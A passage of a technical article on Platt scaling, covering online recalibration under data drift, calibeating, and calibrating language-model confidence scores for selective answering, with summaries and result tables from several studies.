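M ← M + g·gᵀ, then (a, b) ← (a, b) − 10·M⁻¹g.

M takes the place of H in Newton's method, but the algorithm builds it up from the gradients. Suppose the first case has a logit of 2, so the stated probability is 88%, and the outcome is negative. Then g = (1.76, 0.88), and the update gives a = 0.83 and b = −0.08. The next case with a logit of 2 gets a probability of 83%. A positive outcome would have raised the probability only from 88% to 89%, because it was already expected.

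Gupta and Ramdas illustrate the method with three simulated streams of 6,000 cases, each with a classifier trained on the first 1,000:

- In one stream, the share of positives falls from 95% to 5% and the inputs within each class keep their distribution. The correct adjustment is the shift in b derived above, which reaches about −4.9 by the end. A case that the classifier puts at 90% then has a true probability of about 6%.
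- In another, the link between input and outcome weakens until every case has a 50% chance of being positive, so a has to shrink toward zero.
- In the third, the inputs move into a region that the classifier never saw in training, and its predictions end up opposite to the truth. The online fit responds with a negative slope, which reverses the ranking and restores high accuracy.

Since M only grows, the steps get smaller as cases accumulate. Small steps work well while the data source is stable, but after a long stable period they make the method slow to react to a sudden change. Gupta and Ramdas suggest that algorithms designed to do well on the most recent data could perform better.

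### The comparison with the best fixed pair

The theoretical guarantee concerns regret, which is the total log loss of the online forecasts minus that of the best single pair (a, b), chosen afterwards with all T outcomes known. If the classifier's probabilities lie between 0.01 and 0.99 and the comparison covers all pairs with √(a² + b²) ≤ B, then

regret ≤ 2(e^B + 10B)·ln T + 1.

This bound holds for any sequence of cases, however the data change. With B = 2, which includes pairs such as a = 1.5 and b = 1, it is about 506 for 10,000 cases, or 0.05 per case. That is most of the 0.07 that scaling gained in the clinical example, so the bound is weak for a stream of this length. For a million cases, the bound is below 0.001 per case.

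The best fixed slope and intercept can also be a poor standard. If a classifier is right for the first half of a stream and exactly reversed in the second, the best single slope is near zero, and a forecaster can match it by giving every case about the same probability. Low regret also doesn't imply calibration, because the best sigmoid may be miscalibrated even when the data distribution never changes.

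### Calibeating

Gupta and Ramdas add a step that corrects this, following Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022). Like log loss, the Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, changing those forecasts to 40% in hindsight would remove the calibration part and leave refinement unchanged. Foster and Hart proved that, for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, a forecaster can do nearly as well without hindsight by replacing each forecast with the average outcome on earlier occasions when the forecast was the same. In *Proper Calibeating* (2026), they extended this guarantee to every proper measure whose losses change smoothly (in the Lipschitz sense) with the forecast, and showed that it fails for some other bounded proper measures.

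Gupta and Ramdas group the forecasts from online Platt scaling into ten bins. If the current forecast is between 0.7 and 0.8 and 85% of earlier cases in that bin were positive, the method outputs 0.85. They call this version tracking.

Like any binning, tracking loses some information. Gupta and Ramdas measure the loss with sharpness, the squared share of positives in each case's bin, averaged over all cases. If half of all cases are positive, sharpness ranges from 0.25 for a useless forecaster to 0.5 for a perfect one. With ten bins and 10,000 cases, their theorem limits the loss from tracking to about 0.11, nearly half of that range, but the measured losses were around 0.005.

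Tracking does not guarantee calibration, because an opponent who sees each forecast could always choose the outcome the forecast rates less likely. A hedging version has a guarantee because it chooses at random between two neighbouring forecasts, so the opponent cannot know which one to contradict. Its expected calibration error is at most 0.25 after 10,000 cases and 0.07 after a million.

Hedging can produce calibrated forecasts even without a classifier, but those forecasts may be useless. Gupta and Ramdas ran such a method on five years of hourly rain records from Pittsburgh, and it ended up forecasting 35% every time, close to the overall frequency of 37%. The classifier and the online sigmoid separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

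### Experiments on drifting data

Gupta and Ramdas tested the methods on four public data sets about bank marketing, credit default, customer churn and fetal health. They created drift by sorting the cases. For example, they ordered 12,000 bank customers roughly from youngest to oldest, trained a random forest on the first 1,000 and fitted ordinary Platt scaling on the next 1,000. The rest arrived one by one in that order. Another comparison method refitted a and b on all past cases after every 500 new ones. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

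On all four data sets, online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the uncorrected forest, the fixed fit and the periodic refit, and tracking lowered it further. Shuffling the cases to remove drift brought the errors of the methods without tracking closer together, but tracking still had the lowest error.

The periodic refit did almost as well as the online method on the real data and fell far behind only in simulations, so a regular refit may be enough for many users. The calibration error used the same ten bins as tracking, which favours tracking. The ranking stayed the same with bin widths of 0.05 and 0.2, but the method and the measure still shared the same bins.

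### The supply of fresh labels

Online Platt scaling needs a steady supply of outcomes, and in these experiments each one arrived before the next forecast. That is realistic for clicks on advertisements, but when a model predicts whether a patient will have a complication within two years, the newest outcomes describe patients scored two years ago. For this reason, *A Deployment Audit* presents its intercept correction as a retrospective check, not a way to adapt in real time. Some outcomes never arrive. A bank, for instance, learns about repayment only from the applicants it lends to, who are a different population from the applicants it has to score.

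If labels are scarce, fitting only the intercept halves the expected loss from estimation error. But this is sound only if the main change is in the share of positives, and checking that also requires labels.

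## Language models and the confidence that an answer is correct

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. It has no fixed list of classes to choose from when it answers a question, so there is no class score to rescale. Platt scaling still applies if each case is a question paired with the model's answer, and the case is positive when the answer is correct. Fitting it requires a set of graded answers with a score for each.

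A correct answer can have many wordings, so grading takes a rule or a judge. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, used a rule that counted a reading-comprehension answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or shared most of its words. Other researchers have a second language model grade the answers. Platt scaling uses the grades as the true labels, so a lenient grader raises the fitted probabilities and a strict one lowers them.

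The common scores are:

- Token probability, usually the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model computed for the tokens of its answer. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of 0.78.
- A stated percentage, which the model writes next to its answer because the prompt asks for one.
- A judging call, a second prompt that contains the question and the answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct.
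- Agreement between samples, the share of repeated answers that have the same meaning. If 15 of 20 samples name the same city, the score is 0.75.
- A probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text.

Users of a commercial model often have no access to its activations or token probabilities, so they can only use confidence scores derived from its text.

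### Why the raw scores are wrong

In the clinical models, the score was already a logit trained to predict the outcome, so the held-out slope only had to correct for overfitting. Most language-model scores were not trained to predict whether an answer is correct, so more training data would not bring the slope to 1 or the intercept to 0. Held-out fitting has to correct any overfitting and also convert the score into a probability that the answer is correct.

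Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is. If a model gives 50% to "Paris" and 45% to "It is Paris", the first answer scores 50%, although the model gives the right city 95% in total. The score can also be too high. Once a model has written the first half of a wrong name, the second half may be nearly certain, which raises the average token probability of the wrong answer.

The confidence that language models state barely varies with the accuracy of their answers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, asking each for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are common misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%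 in all 22 pairs of model and task, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to a stated confidence that hardly changed with model size.

Probes do learn from correctness labels, but their training can distort the probabilities in other ways. Alves and Vermeersch trained a logistic regression on the activations of Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, using 74,873 answers. About 75% of the training answers were correct. To balance the classes, they multiplied the loss on correct answers by w = 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. For a group of answers of which a fraction p are correct, the expected loss at a stated probability q is then

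−w·p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and it is lowest where

q/(1 − q) = w · p/(1 − p).

The weight divides the odds by 3, which lowers every logit by ln 3, or about 1.1. An answer with a 90% chance of being correct therefore gets a probability of 75%. Platt scaling can undo this exactly with a slope of 1 and an intercept of ln 3.

A difference in grading also accounted for some of the probe's apparent underconfidence. Each training question had one reference answer, while the validation questions had 1.7 on average, so more of the validation answers were marked correct. Grading the validation answers against a single reference lowered accuracy from 81% to 74% and cut the calibration part of the probe's Brier score by about half.

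### Platt scaling compared with other corrections

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, compared four corrections on three kinds of score: token probability, agreement among 20 samples, and how confident the wording of an answer sounds. They used five open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters and tested them on exam questions, reading comprehension and TruthfulQA. They fitted each correction on the first 30% of a data set and tested it on the rest. To score wording, they had three language models, in place of human readers, rate phrases such as "probably" from 0 to 100. These ratings had a correlation of about 0.85 with those of people.

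Each score was a distribution of values rather than one number, and Platt scaling took the logit of the distribution's mean as input. The table shows a version of expected calibration error (ECE) for such distributions, averaged over models and data sets.

| Correction | Wording | Token probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.262 | 0.267 |
| Platt scaling | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
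| Histogram binning | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.080 |

Yeh and colleagues also measured how far the correct grade would shift a reader's belief, with a heavier penalty when readers agree with one another. Platt scaling had the best result in five of the six comparisons, counting a tie with binning. Its lead over binning was at most 0.005 in ECE, while the standard deviations across models and data sets were 0.014 to 0.039. The averages support Platt scaling over no correction and, less firmly, over temperature scaling, but they don't show a clear difference between it and binning.

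Temperature scaling came last on ECE because it has no intercept. Dividing a logit by a positive number never changes its sign, so a confidence above 50% stays above 50%. This is harmless when a two-class network picks the likelier class, but a language model's answer can easily have less than an even chance of being right. If all the stated confidences are above 50% and accuracy is below it, then for every temperature

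ECE > 0.5 − accuracy.

Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters got 25.5% of the ARC questions right, so its ECE after temperature scaling has to exceed 0.245, the gap between its accuracy and 50%. Shen measured an ECE of 0.687 before any correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. In 8 of the 22 pairs, the search for a temperature reached its upper limit of 100, which puts nearly every answer at about 50% confidence. In all eight, the ECE after temperature scaling was within 0.03 of the gap between the model's accuracy and 50%.

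Shen fitted the corrections on only 200 questions per task and tested them on 1,271 ARC and 617 TruthfulQA questions. Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 pairs. In the most accurate pair, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters on ARC, it raised ECE from 0.023 to 0.033. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six pairs, usually by a small margin. The comparison somewhat favours temperature scaling because Shen chose the temperatures by ECE.

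### One scale or one per cluster

Fitting a single slope and intercept assumes that a given score indicates the same probability of a correct answer for every kind of question. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 14 models on three programming tasks: repairing bugs, repairing security flaws, and revising code in response to a reviewer's comment.

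The choice of score mattered even before scaling. A code revision mostly copies existing code, so nearly all its tokens have probabilities close to 1, and a few uncertain edits decide whether it is correct. Averaging the probabilities over all tokens hides those edits. For most models, this average differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 between correct and incorrect revisions. On bug repair, the lowest token probability in the answer differed by 0.13 or more.

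Lin and colleagues applied the sigmoid to the probability instead of its logit and added a ridge penalty. With average token probability, 5 of the 14 models then gave every bug repair nearly the same confidence. The penalty is a likely cause. Near a slope of zero, a fit on n cases with accuracy p and scores of variance v reaches roughly a share

I/(I + λ), with I = n·p(1 − p)·v,

of the slope it would have without the penalty. Suppose there are 1,917 cases, a third of them correct, and λ is 1. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the share is 94%. If it is 0.02, the share is only 15%, and the curve is almost flat. Taking the logit first would have helped, because 0.97 and 0.99 differ by 0.02 as probabilities but by 1.1 as logits. On the reviewer-comment task, the average scores even ranked the revisions better than the lowest token probability did, so the fit was wasting information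 that the scores contained.

For the local version, a second model turned each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar cases. Each cluster got its own slope and intercept. Cases that fitted no cluster got either the global scale or no correction. The table compares the two versions for the lowest token probability, averaged over the 14 models. A revision counts as correct here if it brings the code closer to the accepted fix.

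| Task | ECE, global | ECE, local | Brier score, global | Brier score, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.206 | 0.204 |
| Security repair | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Reviewer comments | 0.185 | 0.104 | 0.230 | 0.211 |

Local scaling nearly halved ECE on the reviewer-comment task, and for one model it cut ECE from 0.24 to 0.08. On the repair tasks, little miscalibration remained after global scaling. In some cases local scaling made calibration worse. For one small model on the reviewer-comment task, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.10 under the stricter rule that a revision must match the accepted fix exactly.

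Lin and colleagues attribute the large gain to errors that differ between kinds of review comment. The gain could also come from a difference between data sources. For the repair tasks, the fitting and test cases came from the same benchmark. For reviewer comments, the fitting cases came from an older collection, and a language model had rewritten the test cases so they wouldn't match text the models might have seen in training. A global scale fitted on one source and tested on another can be wrong for every case. Clustering might partly compensate by matching each test case to the most similar fitting cases. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

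The comparison also favours the local version because its reported results come from the settings that scored best on the calibration measures themselves. The search covered 30 combinations of cluster settings and two rules for the leftover cases. This selection could account for some of the gains of 0.01 or 0.02.

Fitting a separate scale for each cluster requires more labels, because the excess log loss from fitting a scale on n graded revisions is about 1/n. One global scale fitted on 1,917 graded revisions adds about 0.0005, while a scale fitted on a cluster of 50, the smallest size that Lin and colleagues allowed, adds about 0.02 for the cases in that cluster. Keeping the global precision in each of ten clusters would take about 19,000 graded revisions. The grades also apply only to one model's answers, so switching to a new model means grading again. However, separate scales may improve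 discrimination as well as calibration, like the separate fits that Durfee and colleagues used for groups of cases.

### When the wording changes

A confidence score should not change when people phrase the same request differently. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten confidence scores on 11 models with four sets of factual questions. They reworded only the instructions around each question, in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They measured robustness as 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across the wordings that led to the same answer, averaged over questions.

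They also sampled ten answers to each question from the same prompt. Sensitivity measures how much the confidence differs between answers with different meanings, compared with answers that have the same meaning. The table shows token probability before and after Platt scaling on science questions (SciQ) and on questions about mostly obscure facts (PopQA), averaged over the models.

| | SciQ, raw | SciQ, scaled | PopQA, raw | PopQA, scaled |
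|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Sensitivity | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| ECE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| AUC | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The small slope probably caused both the rise in robustness and the fall in sensitivity, because it squeezes all confidences together. If two wordings give the same answer scores of 80% and 70%, a slope of 0.2 with no intercept turns them into 57% and 54%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 3, and so does the gap between two different answers with those scores. A method that gave every answer the same probability would have perfect robustness and no sensitivity. Scaling therefore didn't make the score depend less on wording in any useful sense. It also didn't change the choice between two candidate answers, because their order stayed the same.

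The ECE figures are higher than a good held-out fit should give. The ECE of 0.28 on PopQA is surprising because a slope and intercept fitted on PopQA's own questions should bring average confidence close to average accuracy. Sharing one scale across all four data sets would produce this pattern, making confidence too high on the hard questions and too low on the easy ones.

Almost all of the ten scores had a robustness to rewording of 0.89 or higher on these two data sets, but sensitivity was never above 0.25. A probe on activations from before the model starts to answer had zero sensitivity because it has no information about the answer, yet its AUC was 0.82 on PopQA. Xia and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation, where a confidence that depended only on the question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.83. Such a score helps to decide when to ask a person, because it separates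 easy questions from hard ones, but it cannot help choose between two answers to the same question.

Changing only the instructions is a mild test. Xia and colleagues did not reword the questions themselves, because it is hard to reword many questions without changing their meaning.

### Deciding which answers to accept

The main practical use of these probabilities is selective answering, in which a system acts on an answer if its confidence reaches a cut-off and otherwise sends it to a person. The share of answers it accepts is the coverage. A positive slope preserves the order of the scores, so every cut-off on the scaled probability accepts the same answers as some cut-off on the raw score, and the available combinations of coverage and accuracy stay the same. All 22 slopes in Shen's experiment were positive, so Platt scaling preserved all of these combinations. Isotonic regression reduced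 them because it merges neighbouring scores, turning an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about 5.

Scaling turns the cut-off into a probability that an answer is correct. With a raw cut-off of 0.53, Alves and Vermeersch's probe accepted 62% of the answers, and 95% of those were correct. Undoing the class weight turns 0.53 into a probability of about 77%, so answers just above the cut-off are correct much less often than 95% of the time. The more certain answers raise the average. Someone who wants every accepted answer to have at least a 95% chance of being correct needs a higher cut-off and will accept fewer answers.

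A fitted probability is still an estimate, and a system's owner may want a guarantee. Shen used the 200 fitting questions to compute an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers that holds with 95% confidence. The cut-off qualifies if this limit is below the tolerated error rate. With a tolerated rate of 20%, only three of the 22 pairs qualified:

| Model and task | Coverage on test questions | Error rate among accepted answers |
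|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No pair qualified at 10%, probably because 200 questions were too few to certify even the best model, which got about 8% of them wrong. If a system accepts all 200 answers at a cut-off fixed in advance, the upper confidence limit on its error rate stays below 10% only if it makes at most 12 errors (6%). Choosing among 20 possible cut-offs requires a stricter test, which allows at most 8 errors (4%). The guarantee also holds only for questions from the same source as those used to choose the cut-off. When Shen reused cut-offs chosen on ARC for TruthfulQA, the error rates of all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit.

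A weak score limits coverage more than a small sample does. The AUC of the stated confidences ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters got 89% of the ARC questions right, but its AUC was 0.51, so its stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The best slope for such a score is close to zero, and Platt scaling then gives every answer a probability near 89%. That probability is accurate, but it doesn't help a person decide which answers to check first.

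Alves and Vermeersch measured the same limit on one model with six kinds of score. They fitted a and b to the logit of each score by ten-fold cross-fitting on 10,705 graded answers. The text classifier in the table is a random forest that uses only the question, its source passage and the answer. Laya is a separate model built to return probabilities for yes-or-no questions. The last column shows the coverage at which 95% of accepted answers are correct.

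| Score | AUC | ECE, raw | ECE, scaled | Brier score, raw | Brier score, scaled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Text classifier | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 22.7% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Judging call | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
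| Stated percentage | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |

Before scaling, the probe's ECE was three times that of the stated percentage. Someone choosing by ECE would have picked the stated percentage, which cannot support a 95% cut-off because it took only 8 distinct values across all the answers and was highest for many wrong ones. After scaling, all the scores were about equally well calibrated, and their Brier scores ranked them in roughly the same order as their AUCs. The stated percentage does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its Brier score stayed at 0.15, about what a system would get by giving every answer the overall accuracy of 80%.

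Accepting 62% of the answers at 95% accuracy leaves the rest for review, and about 43% of those are wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. The share accepted was nearly the same when Alves and Vermeersch chose the cut-off on nine tenths of the answers and tested it on the remaining tenth.

These figures come from one small model, and 98% of the answers come from a single reading-comprehension benchmark. On the 164 TruthfulQA answers alone, the probe had an AUC of 0.62 and the judging call 0.66, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The probe still had the highest AUC on each of six other question sets, where the model's accuracy was 65%. However, its coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, even with a cut-off chosen on the new answers, and no other score's coverage exceeded 0.4%. Alves and Vermeersch did not test whether the fitted a and b carry over to those sets.

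Increasing coverage requires a better score. The token probability in the table covers only the tokens of the short answer. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged over everything the model wrote, including the explanation and formatting, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Adjusting the slope and intercept could not have made up that difference.
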